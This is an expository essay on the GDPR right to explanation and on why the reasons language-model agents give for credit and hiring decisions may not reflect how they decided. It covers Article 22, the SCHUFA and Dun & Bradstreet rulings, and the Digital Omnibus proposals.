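# The GDPR right to explanation and the limits of explaining language-model decisions

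## How a language model comes to decide about a person

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's general law on the use of personal data, has applied since May 2018. It includes what lawyers call the right to explanation. When an organisation makes a decision about a person by automated means alone, and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, that person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Older automated decisions typically came from a scoring formula or a set of written rules, which somebody could look up. Organisations have begun to hand parts of this work to large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and continue a given text with more text. If asked, such a model will also produce a well-written reason for a refusal. That reason may not have much to do with how the model arrived at the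 refusal, and understanding why requires knowing what happens between the model receiving the person's file and producing the word "refuse".

### From text to a decision

A language model works on numbers, so the software first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a long list of numbers, called its embedding. Words with related meanings have similar embeddings. *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (Barberá, 2025), a report that the European Data Protection Board commissioned from an outside expert, gives the example of "king" and "queen".

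The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an operation called attention mixes into every token's list some information from other tokens in the text, with weights that the model computes afresh for each text. A second operation then transforms each list separately. The word "park" comes out with different numbers depending on whether the surrounding words concern a car or a lawn. Engineers call these intermediate numbers activations. After the last layer the model has a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

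$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which the operator can set (plain softmax has $T = 1$). Barberá describes the model as taking the most probable token. Many systems instead sample the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a lower temperature makes the most probable tokens even more likely to be chosen. The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete.

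Suppose an answer must begin with either "approve" or "refuse", and for one loan file "refuse" scores 2 and "approve" scores 1. At $T = 1$, the probability of "refuse" is about 73% and that of "approve" about 27%. A system that always takes the most probable token refuses this applicant every time, while one that samples approves the same file in roughly one run out of four. In both cases the model outputs a token, which counts as a decision mainly because an organisation acts on it.

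The scores depend on the model's parameters, which typically number in the billions. During training, software compares the model's predictions with the text that actually came next, works out how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts all of them slightly. It repeats this thousands or millions of times. Later training pushes the same parameters towards answers that human raters prefer. Nobody writes down how much a change of address should count against a borrower. If the model has such a weighting, it is a by-product of learning to predict text and is stored unlabelled somewhere in the parameters.

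### What an agent adds

A language model cannot fetch a credit file on its own. An organisation needs a language-model agent for that, which the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) defines in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) as an AI system that uses language models to meet a goal. In practice, an agent is ordinary software wrapped around a model. The software gives the model written instructions and any records it has retrieved. The model may then output a request for a tool, such as a database search or a calculator. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Barberá, following the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes workflows, in which programmers fix the order of the steps in code, from agents in the strict sense, in which the model's output determines which tool is used next. In such an agent,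 the token-by-token process described above can also determine which evidence is looked at.

The following invented case is the running example from here on. An applicant asks a lender in the EU for a consumer loan of €10,000, to be repaid over three years at €320 a month. The lender has instructed an agent to assess each such application and approve or refuse it. On the first call, the model receives the instructions and the application form, and outputs a request for the applicant's bank statements. On the second, it receives the statements and passes the salary payments to a calculator, which returns an average of €1,900 a month. On the third, it outputs a request for a credit file, which contains an ordinary repayment record and three recent changes of address. On the fourth, with all of this now in its input, the model outputs "refuse" and a sentence stating that the applicant's income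 is too low for the instalment, with no mention of the address changes. The lender sends this out without anyone having looked at it.

The addresses may have made no difference, or leaving them out might have given "approve" the higher score and changed the decision. The written reason could be the same in either case, because the model produced both the refusal and the reason as likely continuations of the text so far. Once the text contains a modest salary and the word "refuse", a remark about low income is likely to follow.

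### Language models in actual decisions

Real lenders have gone part of the way towards this. In May 2026 the Canadian bank TD (2026) announced an agent for mortgage and home-equity applications. It sorts the client's documents, extracts figures, calculates income, checks the figures against selected policy requirements, searches for discrepancies and writes a summary memo for the underwriter. The bank's early figures show that this takes under three minutes on average, down from 15 hours. According to American Banker's *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions*, the agent has been in use since January and a human credit adjudicator makes the decision. The adjudicator therefore works from a memo that the model wrote. Patrick Hall of George Washington University, who thought well of the project overall, warned in the same article that people who check the output of such systems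 can get bored and fail to check everything carefully.

*MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that firms besides TD have begun using mortgage agents alongside human loan officers, although no public test of such agents existed. Toles, Lu and colleagues, some of whom work for a vendor, Tidalwave, built one. The best closed-source model scored 80.8% on F1, a measure that falls when a model flags things wrongly or misses them. They also found systematic biases in how the models perceived foreignness from non-English names. One would not expect a written reason for refusing a mortgage to mention the applicant's name.

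The clearest example of a model deciding alone is still only planned. EnterpriseAM's *Can AI promise Egypt’s lenders more borrowers and fewer bad loans?* (2026) reports that the Egyptian fintech Klivvr expects soon to let AI agents make underwriting decisions without human approval. Klivvr would then work like the invented lender, but outside the EU.

Hiring shows the same division of labour, whatever kind of model does the scoring. Mondaq's *AEPD Warns On Use Of AI In Recruitment* describes a company's planned tool for analysing CVs, scoring applications and ranking them. The company maintained that a human would always make the final decision. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) still issued a formal warning, insisting that the human must be able to reach a conclusion not predetermined by the tool's score. There is separate case law on how much human involvement takes a decision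 outside Article 22, the GDPR's provision on automated decisions.

### The missing rule

The decisions of some automated systems are easy to explain. *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* (Douglas, 2025) gives the example of a decision tree for credit scoring, a model that applies a fixed series of tests to income, employment, credit history and loan amount and follows a branch after each one. Anyone can trace an application's path through the tree and tell the applicant where it turned towards refusal.

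The obvious place to look for a lending threshold in an agent is its instructions, though there are others. The instructions may not contain one. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of tests for discrimination by agents, the lending agent is told to decide whether to approve the application and to assign an interest tier from 1 to 5. Its instructions set no minimum income and no ceiling on the instalment as a share of income. *AgentFairBench* varies the wording that follows. One version tells the model to decide directly, another to reason step by step first, and another to simulate an advocate and a sceptical reviewer who argue the case. None of these versions adds a lending threshold.

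A bank would presumably write longer instructions than that. Parts of a real agent are also fully explicit. TD's developers have the model pass its arithmetic to a calculator or spreadsheet, since language models are unreliable at sums, and one can read the steps a calculator follows to annualise a salary. One can also read a policy limit that ordinary code enforces. If the invented lender's software refused this application because it refuses every instalment above a fixed share of income, the explanation would be short and correct. But the lender in the example has no such limit, so after the calculator returned €1,900, the model used its parameters to produce the decision.

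Even a careful lender may be unable to supply the missing rule, since a bank may choose a language model precisely because nobody could write the rules down. Chad Koziel of TD told American Banker that the bank could not use a rules-based system because pay stubs arrive at different times of year, some applicants have rental income to add, and some documents are blurry phone photos. He did not think rules could reliably cover all of this, which is why the bank previously had people do the work. Older credit models use features that an analyst has defined beforehand, such as the number of missed payments, so one can at least list what went in. The research prototype in *LendNova* (2026) deliberately skips this step and assesses risk directly from the raw text of credit-bureau records.

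Secrecy is at most part of the reason these decisions are hard to explain. A lender that runs a model on its own machines can store every parameter and activation behind a refusal, but this complete record of the computation is an enormous quantity of unlabelled numbers. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) write in *Explainability of Large Language Models* that how a language model predicts the next token is not generally understandable by humans. A lender that rents the model from a vendor usually won't have the record at all.

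### Who owes the explanation

The GDPR assigns duties by role. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how personal data are processed, which in this example is the lender. The data subject is the person the data are about, here the applicant. A processor is an organisation that handles personal data on the controller's behalf. The company that runs the model for the lender would normally be a processor.

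Controllers are harder to tell from processors when an agent draws on several outside services. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, lists this among the new risks of agents in *Tech futures*. According to Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD*, the Spanish authority's guidance is that a service that processes personal data to provide agent functions is typically a processor, while an external register that the agent consults may be a controller. The credit bureau in the example is probably such a register. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* reports the authority's view that what an agent does remains legally attributable to the organisation that deploys it, here the lender, however autonomously the agent operates. *Explain Yourself* (Evans, Nance and colleagues, 2025) points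 out that the duty to explain falls on the controller even where somebody else built the technology. It adds that a controller will have to ask its vendor how the system works, and major vendors may not tell it more than they have already published.

### The apparent conflict

The lender thus owes the applicant an explanation, and what it has to hand is a sentence about income that the model wrote. The difficulty can be put as a short argument:

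1. The law requires an account of how the decision was actually reached.
2. The accounts available for language models do not reliably give one.
3. So a controller that relies on those accounts fails its duty.

Douglas argues that explanations constructed afterwards for a complex model are only approximations, with no guarantee of accuracy. He concludes that the law should confine fully automated decisions to models whose workings people can follow. Evans and colleagues do not think that meaningful information always requires a fully interpretable model, but they agree that an organisation is in breach if it cannot explain how it reached a decision.

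The first premise contains two claims: that the duty covers the decision at all, and that the duty concerns how the decision was actually made. The section on Article 22 examines the first claim. The sections on what the GDPR requires an explanation to say and on explanation duties in other laws examine the second claim. The second premise requires a standard of faithfulness, roughly that an explanation correctly states what produced the decision. The section on faithful explanations, plausible explanations and justifications sets out this standard. Three sections then apply it to the available accounts: the reasons a model gives after deciding, the reasoning it writes beforehand, and the explanations that researchers compute from its inputs and internals. The step to the conclusion matters most if controllers have nothing better to rely on. The sections on contest and human review and on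 checkable decision procedures examine whether they do.

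## Decisions covered by Article 22

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives the applicant a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", at least for the automated decisions that Article 22 describes. A lender whose refusals fall outside Article 22 may have to tell the applicant considerably less. A fairly small change, such as putting an employee between the agent and the applicant, might be enough to take the refusals outside the article.

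### The text of the article

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. Three conditions must all be met: there is a decision about the person, automated processing alone produced it, and its effects are serious enough.

The GDPR does not define "decision". The main guidance on how serious a decision's effects must be comes from the Article 29 Working Party, the body in which national data protection authorities met before the GDPR applied. It finalised its guidelines on automated decision-making and profiling in February 2018, and its successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), endorsed them that May. Cancelling a contract or denying a statutory benefit is a legal effect. Refusing a loan usually isn't, since nobody has a legal right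 to a loan, but the guidelines count decisions about access to credit among those that can affect a person to a similar degree. Recital 71, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. There is therefore little room for argument that the invented lender's refusal meets all three conditions, since the agent refused the application and no person reviewed it.

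Paragraph 1 is worded as a right, and lawyers used to disagree about whether a person had to invoke it. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled this in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, reading the paragraph as a prohibition in principle that applies whether or not anyone objects. The lender's refusal is therefore unlawful from the start unless an exception in paragraph 2 covers it.

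Paragraph 2 has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. The lender would have difficulty relying on any of them. Under the guidelines, a fully automated decision isn't necessary for a contract if an effective and less intrusive method exists, and banks have long employed people to read loan applications. The guidelines accept, however, that the quantity of data can make routine human involvement impractical. Consent must be freely given, which is doubtful if an applicant who refuses gets neither a loan nor a human assessment. The lender can rely on a statute only if one authorises the decision and contains its own safeguards.

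If the lender relies on contract or consent, paragraph 3 requires safeguards. The applicant must at least be able to give their point of view, contest the decision, and have a human at the lender intervene. These rights come after the refusal, so they don't make it a human decision.

Paragraph 4 forbids basing such a decision on special categories of personal data, which include data on health, religion, ethnic origin and trade union membership. It makes exceptions if the person explicitly consents to the use of those data or if a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest, in both cases with suitable safeguards. This rule is awkward for an agent that reads raw bank statements, because three months of payments can easily include payments to a clinic, a church and a union. The lender may not want to use this information, but the model receives the whole statement, and the lender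 cannot look up whether the clinic payment affected the refusal. To show that it complied with paragraph 4, the lender would need the same kind of knowledge about the decision that it lacks when the applicant asks for an explanation.

### The SCHUFA judgment

The article's wording suggests that one organisation both processes the data and decides, but in credit scoring two organisations divide this work. SCHUFA, a German company, sells banks scores that estimate how likely people are to meet their payment commitments. In case C-634/21, a bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete some that she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose the factors it used or their weights. It added that its customers made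 the actual decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse took no action against SCHUFA. She sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision.

The Court ruled on 7 December 2023 that a credit score can itself be a decision under Article 22 where a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. To assess the score's effects, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

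The Court's main reason was that the opposite answer would leave a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision and the score were mere preparation, the woman could not demand the information under Article 15(1)(h) from SCHUFA. She could ask the bank, but the bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The Court's reading puts the duties on the company that has the information. A later case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, addressed what that company has to disclose.

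The Court did not set a numerical threshold for "draws strongly". Reliance in "almost all cases" was clearly enough, while a bank that gave the score a tenth of the weight would presumably not be drawing strongly on it. A score can also be decisive in only one direction. If low scores nearly always lead to refusal while high scores let the application proceed to further checks, the score looks like the decision for applicants with low scores and like one input among several for everyone else.

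### An agent that only recommends

Suppose instead that the agent reads the same documents and outputs "recommend refusal" with its sentence about income, and the lender's employee then issues the refusal. This may still be an automated decision, depending partly on whose agent it is.

SCHUFA applies almost directly if an outside company runs its own assessment service, decides how the service uses people's data and sells the lender a recommendation. The recommendation takes the place of the score. If the lender follows it in nearly every case, the outside company has made an automated decision and owes the duties that go with it. Whether the output is a sentence or a percentage makes little difference, since the Court's reasoning does not depend on the format.

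More commonly, the vendor is a processor working on the lender's instructions, and the recommendation is the lender's own. The judgment fits this case less well, because there is no third party and the lender can't point to another company as the one that decided. One could still argue that the agent is the real decision-maker when an employee draws strongly on its recommendation, and the Court's worry about circumvention supports this. But an experienced underwriter who reads every file properly and agrees with a good agent 97 times out of 100 also draws strongly on it in some sense, and it would be odd to call those decisions solely automated. Within a single organisation, the older test based on the word "solely" is more useful, which is whether the human contributed anything.

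TD's mortgage agent, which writes a memo for a human adjudicator, is further from the solely automated decisions that Article 22 covers than a system that recommends an outcome. If the memo leaves the conclusion open, it leaves more of the decision to the adjudicator than a recommendation would, although it can still make one conclusion look obvious.

### Human involvement that counts

Under the 2018 guidelines, a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies the system's output without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight must be meaningful "rather than just a token gesture". The person carrying it out needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The controller should also record how far humans are involved, and at what stage, in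 its data protection impact assessment.

In practice, a reviewer may meet some of these requirements but not others. A junior employee may understand a file well but have no power to overrule the agent. A senior employee may have that power but see only the agent's one-sentence reason, and so be unable to review anything the sentence leaves out. In the running example, that would include the three changes of address.

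The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the test on 4 April 2023, in cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its systems flagged possible fraud. It maintained that staff in a specialist risk team had examined the cases first. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the Court of Appeal found that Uber had failed to show that the human involvement was much more than purely symbolic. Uber had not explained, for instance, what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and nobody had heard the drivers before their accounts were deactivated. The drivers lost their income from the app, so the effects were plainly serious.

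The Ola ruling of the same day concerned outputs produced well before a dismissal. The court applied Article 22 to Ola's automated fraud-probability score for drivers, about eight months before the Court of Justice reached a similar result for credit scores.

Uber lost its case even though it could name a team, a location and a procedure, because it could not show what the team's work added. A lender that says "our staff review every refusal" should expect a court to ask what that review adds. These national rulings do not bind courts in other member states, but their approach follows closely from the guidelines, which authorities across the EU share.

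### Fast approvals, shortlists and filters

No rule sets a minimum review time. A clerk who approves each of the agent's outputs in eight seconds may have time to check that a form has a signature, but not to read three months of bank statements and a credit file. If a refusal rests on those documents, the clerk has not considered the relevant data, and the decision is very probably still automated.

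The lender might reply that its clerk rarely disagrees with the agent because the agent is rarely wrong. A low rate of overruling cannot by itself show whether this is the reason. The lender could find out by adding files with deliberate errors to the queue and counting how many the clerk catches. Without such a test, it would be relying on the clerk's job title, much as Uber did. The section on human review takes up the empirical question of how carefully people check a model's output in general.

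Shortlists are harder because the human may do an excellent job. For example, an agent might rank 300 applicants for a post, and a manager might then read the top ten applications thoroughly, interview four people and hire one. The manager made the decision about those ten, although the ranking may have influenced it, but no human considered the other 290. Each applicant is a separate data subject, so the manager's care with the top ten doesn't help the rest.

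The agent's ranking determined which applicants were among the 290 left out. The employer could argue that the manager decided about them by choosing to read only ten, but the manager made that choice without knowing who would be eleventh. It also doesn't seem to matter that the manager could have scrolled further down, since the test in the guidelines is actual influence on the result. The effect on the applicants is also likely to be serious enough. Recital 71's other example is e-recruiting without human intervention, and the guidelines include decisions that deny somebody an employment opportunity. The employer's better defence is to accept that the exclusion was an automated decision and argue that the contract exception permits it.

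The guidelines describe a nearly identical case, in which a popular employer receives tens of thousands of applications and cannot practically find suitable candidates without first sifting them by fully automated means. They say that automated decision-making may then be necessary for a contract. This helps an employer with 30,000 applicants much more than one with 300. But an exclusion that relies on an exception in Article 22 is still an Article 22 decision, so the excluded applicants get the safeguards of paragraph 3 and the right to an explanation.

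In a chain of agents, the step that decides a person's case can be easy to miss. The lender could split its agent into four. The first checks that the documents are complete and plausible, the second calculates income, the third looks for signs of fraud, and the fourth drafts a recommendation, which an underwriter carefully reviews. If the first agent screens out 400 of 1,000 applications as implausible, the lender can still truthfully report that a human reviews every recommendation, even though those 400 applications never reached the underwriter.

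The sensible approach is to apply Article 22 to the step that ends the process for that person. SCHUFA supports this, since the Court refused to treat an early calculation as mere preparation when it practically settled the outcome. Not every early step qualifies. The first agent's action has a serious effect if it closes the file, but not if it merely requests a missing payslip and the application continues once the applicant sends it.

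The case is less clear when the early agent rejects no applicants but shapes what the underwriter sees. It might never request a document that would have helped the applicant, or it might describe an irregular but adequate income as "unstable". The underwriter then considers all the data in the file, but the agent has left the file incomplete. The guidelines predate such systems and do not address this directly. A court could hold that "all the relevant data" includes what the agent left out, or that a competent human made the decision and Article 22 does not apply. The first reading seems closer to the purpose of the rule. In either case, the lender would be in a much stronger position if the underwriter could open the original documents and regularly did so.

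### The proposed change to the article

This section describes Article 22 as it stands, but EU legislators are negotiating over its wording. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus, set out amendments to the GDPR and several other digital laws. It would have replaced paragraphs 1 and 2 of Article 22. The proposed wording, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the three existing exceptions applies. The contract exception would apply even if the decision could be taken in some other way.

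The wording "may, only where" in the new opening sentence is still a prohibition with exceptions, which is how the Court of Justice already reads the article. The new sentence therefore changes less than it might appear to, but it would remove the explicit statement that the data subject has a right.

The addition to the contract exception would change much more. At present, a lender has to explain why it needs automation when people could assess the applications. The Commission's wording would largely remove that requirement, and the lender would have to show only that the decision itself was necessary for the contract. Because a lender always has to decide whether to lend, the exception would cover practically every automated loan decision, including the invented agent's. Recital 38 of the proposal justifies the change on grounds of legal certainty. This argument has some merit, because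 a human could in principle take almost any decision, so a strict enough reading of "necessary" would leave the exception empty. The recital adds that a controller with several equally effective automated solutions should use the less intrusive one, but this compares automated solutions only with each other, not with human assessment.

The amendment would have left paragraph 3 unchanged, so the applicant would have kept the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. The access right in Article 15 would still have referred to decisions under Article 22. Fully automated decisions would have been lawful in more cases, and controllers would have owed explanations for them.

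Critics still saw the change as a loss of protection. *The Digital Omnibus*, from the European digital rights network EDRi, calls it a proposal to weaken one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions. The objection is strongest for the contract exception. A company that no longer has to justify doing without human assessors has less reason to keep any, and the safeguards in paragraph 3 help only applicants who know about and use them.

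The Council, in which the governments of the member states negotiate, first moved away from the proposal. Its draft of 20 February 2026 dropped the change to the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), which welcomed this. In April the Council's presidency, the member state that chairs the negotiations, circulated a second compromise. The explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), reports that several delegations had asked for a text on Article 22. The compromise kept the prohibition with limited exemptions and the "rights-based nature" of the current provision, but it also brought back the Commission's point about contracts, in recital 38. Descriptions of the change as dead are therefore not quite accurate. The 21 May draft of that recital, in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), begins from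 the data subject's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, but still allows a controller to automate a decision that a human could also take.

It matters that this is in a recital. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) describes a similar move from articles to recitals and EDPB guidance for several of the package's GDPR reforms, and points out that recitals can influence interpretation but aren't binding in the way the operative text is. A lender could cite recital 38 against the guidelines' strict reading of "necessary", and a court would probably take it seriously, but it could also hold that the meaning of "necessary" in the article hasn't changed.

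The governments expected to agree at the end of June. *Digital Omnibus*, a notice from the Czech IT association AAVIT, records that Germany and seven other member states asked for more time, and the item came off the agenda. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Germany reportedly objected over cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment.

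Accounts of the October position concentrate on personal data, AI training and cookies. *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, a fairly detailed summary from the Society for Computers & Law, lists no change to Article 22. This is weak evidence that the article is untouched, since a summary could easily omit a clarification in a recital. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* links to the authoritative wording, Council document ST 14756/26. A controller whose plans depend on the contract exception should check both recital 38 and the amendments to Article 22 in that document.

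The European Parliament does not yet have a position. Rudl gives February 2027 as the expected date. Parliament, the Council and the Commission will then negotiate the final text. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, drawing on the privacy organisation noyb, reports that most members of the centre-right European People's Party have tended to favour looser digital rules, while centre-left members have defended the existing ones and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals. The current Article 22 governs the lender's refusal until a new law applies.

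## What the GDPR requires an explanation to say

The invented lender's refusal is an automated decision under Article 22, so the lender must give the applicant "meaningful information about the logic involved". This could mean describing its system in general terms, or telling this particular applicant why it refused them. Lawyers disagreed about which it meant for most of a decade, and the Court of Justice settled part of the question in February 2025.

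### The provisions

Three articles of the GDPR require a controller to disclose that it uses automated decision-making, give meaningful information about the logic involved, and set out the significance and envisaged consequences for the person. Article 13(2)(f) applies when the controller collects data from the person directly, as the lender does with the application form. Article 14(2)(g) applies when the data come from somewhere else, such as a credit bureau. Under both, the controller must provide the information without being asked. Under Article 13 it must do so when it collects the data, which is normally before any decision exists. Article 15(1)(h) applies when the person requests the information, which can be after a refusal.

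Article 12(1) requires the information to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, in clear and plain language. A controller normally has a month to answer a request and cannot charge for the answer.

The phrase "explanation of the decision" appears only in Recital 71 of the GDPR, where the safeguards for automated decisions include the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Article 22(3), the binding list of safeguards, does not mention an explanation. Much of the early dispute was about whether the legislators had left it out on purpose.

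### Whether the right exists

Goodman and Flaxman (2017), in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, made the idea widely known among computer scientists. They read the information duties and the limits on automated decisions together as allowing people to ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. They thought an adequate explanation would at least relate the input features to the prediction, for example by showing which features mattered most.

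Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of a specific decision, and argued that the GDPR provides only for the first. Recital 71 is not binding, and the legislators had considered stronger wording for Article 22 but left it out. A notice under Article 13 comes before the decision, so it can only describe the system. Article 15 repeats the same words, and "envisaged consequences" also refers to the future, so they saw no reason to read more into it. They considered this a weakness in the law and proposed ways to fix it.

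Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, argued that information is "meaningful" if the person can use it, especially to exercise their other rights under the GDPR. A general description of credit scoring does little to help someone contest a refusal. They also doubted that the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision was so important. If a model is fixed, a complete description of it together with the person's data already determines the result.

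That last point is persuasive for a decision tree but much less so for a language-model agent. Nobody could read the complete description, and if the lender samples the model's output, even the parameters and the file together give only a probability of refusal. The argument from the word "meaningful" doesn't depend on any of this, and it turned out to be more important.

### The refused phone contract

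In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), a mobile phone operator had refused to enter into or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman known as CK. It relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that rates people's creditworthiness. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved in the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to disclose more than it already had.

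The company had told CK little beyond her score and the fact that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this did not explain how the score had come about and that the company had breached Article 15(1)(h). The ruling became final, but the company provided nothing further. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that CK had already received enough information, and she sued again.

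The Vienna Administrative Court had to determine exactly what the company should disclose. It noticed that the score CK had been given indicated very good credit standing, although according to the profile behind the refusal she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. The court saw clear signs that the company had given her false information.

It appointed an expert, who drew up a list of the minimum CK would need:

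- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the company had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

With this list, CK or somebody helping her could recalculate the score. The expert also wanted the company to supply other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, produced under the same rule, so she could check that the company was using the formula it disclosed. The Vienna court thought the right would be useless without a way to check, since any controller could provide incorrect information. It referred the matter to the Court of Justice, which waited for its own SCHUFA judgment and then ruled on 27 February 2025. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that the Court proceeded on the basis that the credit score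 was itself a "decision".

### "Procedure and principles actually applied"

The CJEU began by comparing the wording in different languages. Some versions require the information to be useful or relevant, others require it to be important, and the English "meaningful" can mean both intelligible and valuable. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information must satisfy all of them. For "logic involved", the Czech and Polish versions use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles". These words are the source of the judgment's central requirement that the controller explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to obtain a specific result.

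The Court then considered the right's purpose, which for automated decisions is mainly to let people give their view and contest the outcome. They cannot do this properly unless they understand the reasons for the decision. The Court concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result. Recital 71 supported this interpretation, but the right itself comes from the binding article. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi's main conclusion therefore no longer describes the law, and the Court's reasoning is close to that of Selbst and Powles. The Court did not say how the same words can cover a notice given before the decision. Presumably the controller describes the system in advance and adds the details when someone asks about a result.

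The Court added that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be a sufficient explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible. The lender in the running example has stored the instructions, the four calls to the model, the calculator's result and all the documents. Sending the applicant this whole log would not meet the duty to explain, and neither would sending the model's parameters, if the lender had them. But complexity does not excuse a controller from explaining. The Court drew on the 2018 guidelines in saying that the controller should find a simple way to convey the rationale or the criteria.

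The Court suggested that, for profiling like that of CK, the Vienna court could find it transparent and intelligible enough to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. The loan applicant might learn, for instance, that the agent would have approved the same file with an average monthly income of €2,300. The Court wrote that a national court "could, inter alia, find" this sufficient, so such an explanation is an option and not a general requirement. Researchers call explanations of this kind counterfactual explanations, and the section on explanations computed from a model's inputs and internals examines how they are produced.

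In the English version of the judgment, paragraph 61 requires the controller to describe the procedure so that the person can understand "which" of their data was used, which suggests that a list of documents might be enough. But the Court's press release, the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The press release isn't binding, but an automatically generated summary on the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch likewise covers how the controller used the data. The German version is the authentic one because German was the language of the case, so a lender that plans to send only a list of inputs would do well to check it first.

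### Checking whether the explanation is true

The Vienna court had asked whether the information must allow the person to determine that the decision was actually based on it. Richard de la Tour (2024), the advocate general who advised the Court before it ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, said yes. He said people must be able to check that there is an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and criteria used and the result. He didn't think the controller had to disclose the algorithm, which most people could not follow. The controller would instead describe its method, the criteria and their weighting. Anonymised examples of similar cases might also help.

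The CJEU adopted several passages of this opinion, including the one about a genuine right to an explanation, but not the one about a verifiable causal link. It dealt with accuracy more narrowly, saying that people can check whether their personal data are correct because the opening words of Article 15(1) already entitle them to see those data. CK could therefore find out whether the company had her date of birth right, but she could not learn from the data whether her date of birth had lowered her score.

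The Court addressed the mismatch between the good score and the refusal. If the company had sent the operator a profile that it withheld from CK, she was entitled to that profile. If that profile differed from the result disclosed to her, the company had to explain the difference, as well as the procedure and principles behind the actual result. A controller therefore can't comply by accurately describing a calculation other than the one that led to the refusal.

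CK can understand a short explanation in plain language, but she still can't use it to recalculate her score. The formula would have let her do that, though she might not have understood it. The Court put intelligibility first, which is sensible for most people most of the time, but the Vienna court had asked its question because of doubts about the company's honesty.

### Trade secrets

Companies that withhold information about their scoring often invoke trade secrets, as both SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet did. Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, where it would compromise a business or trade secret of the controller or a third party. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a provision, because the competing interests must be weighed case by case and a member state cannot decide the result in advance. Trade secrets and third parties' data still count in that weighing, but under Recital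 63 they should not lead to a refusal of all information.

A controller that believes the information contains secrets must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person gets to see. A company can still argue that its weights are secret, but it no longer decides whether that argument succeeds. Richard de la Tour expected serious conflicts to be uncommon, since the controller does not have to disclose the algorithm. The procedure is less clear. A company might have to consult the authority as soon as it receives a request, or only once somebody complains. A law firm's note, Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, predicts further questions about when and how companies should do so.

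When a lender uses a vendor's language model, many of the trade secrets belong to the vendor. The GDPR partly covers this situation, since Article 58(1)(e) allows an authority to demand all necessary information from the processor as well as the controller. But an authority would learn very little from the model's parameters. It would learn more from the lender's instructions, the log of the agent's calls and a chance to rerun the file on the same version of the model. The lender may well regard its instructions as a trade secret too, in which case the authority or court would read them and decide whether the applicant should see them too.

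### A strict and a lenient reading

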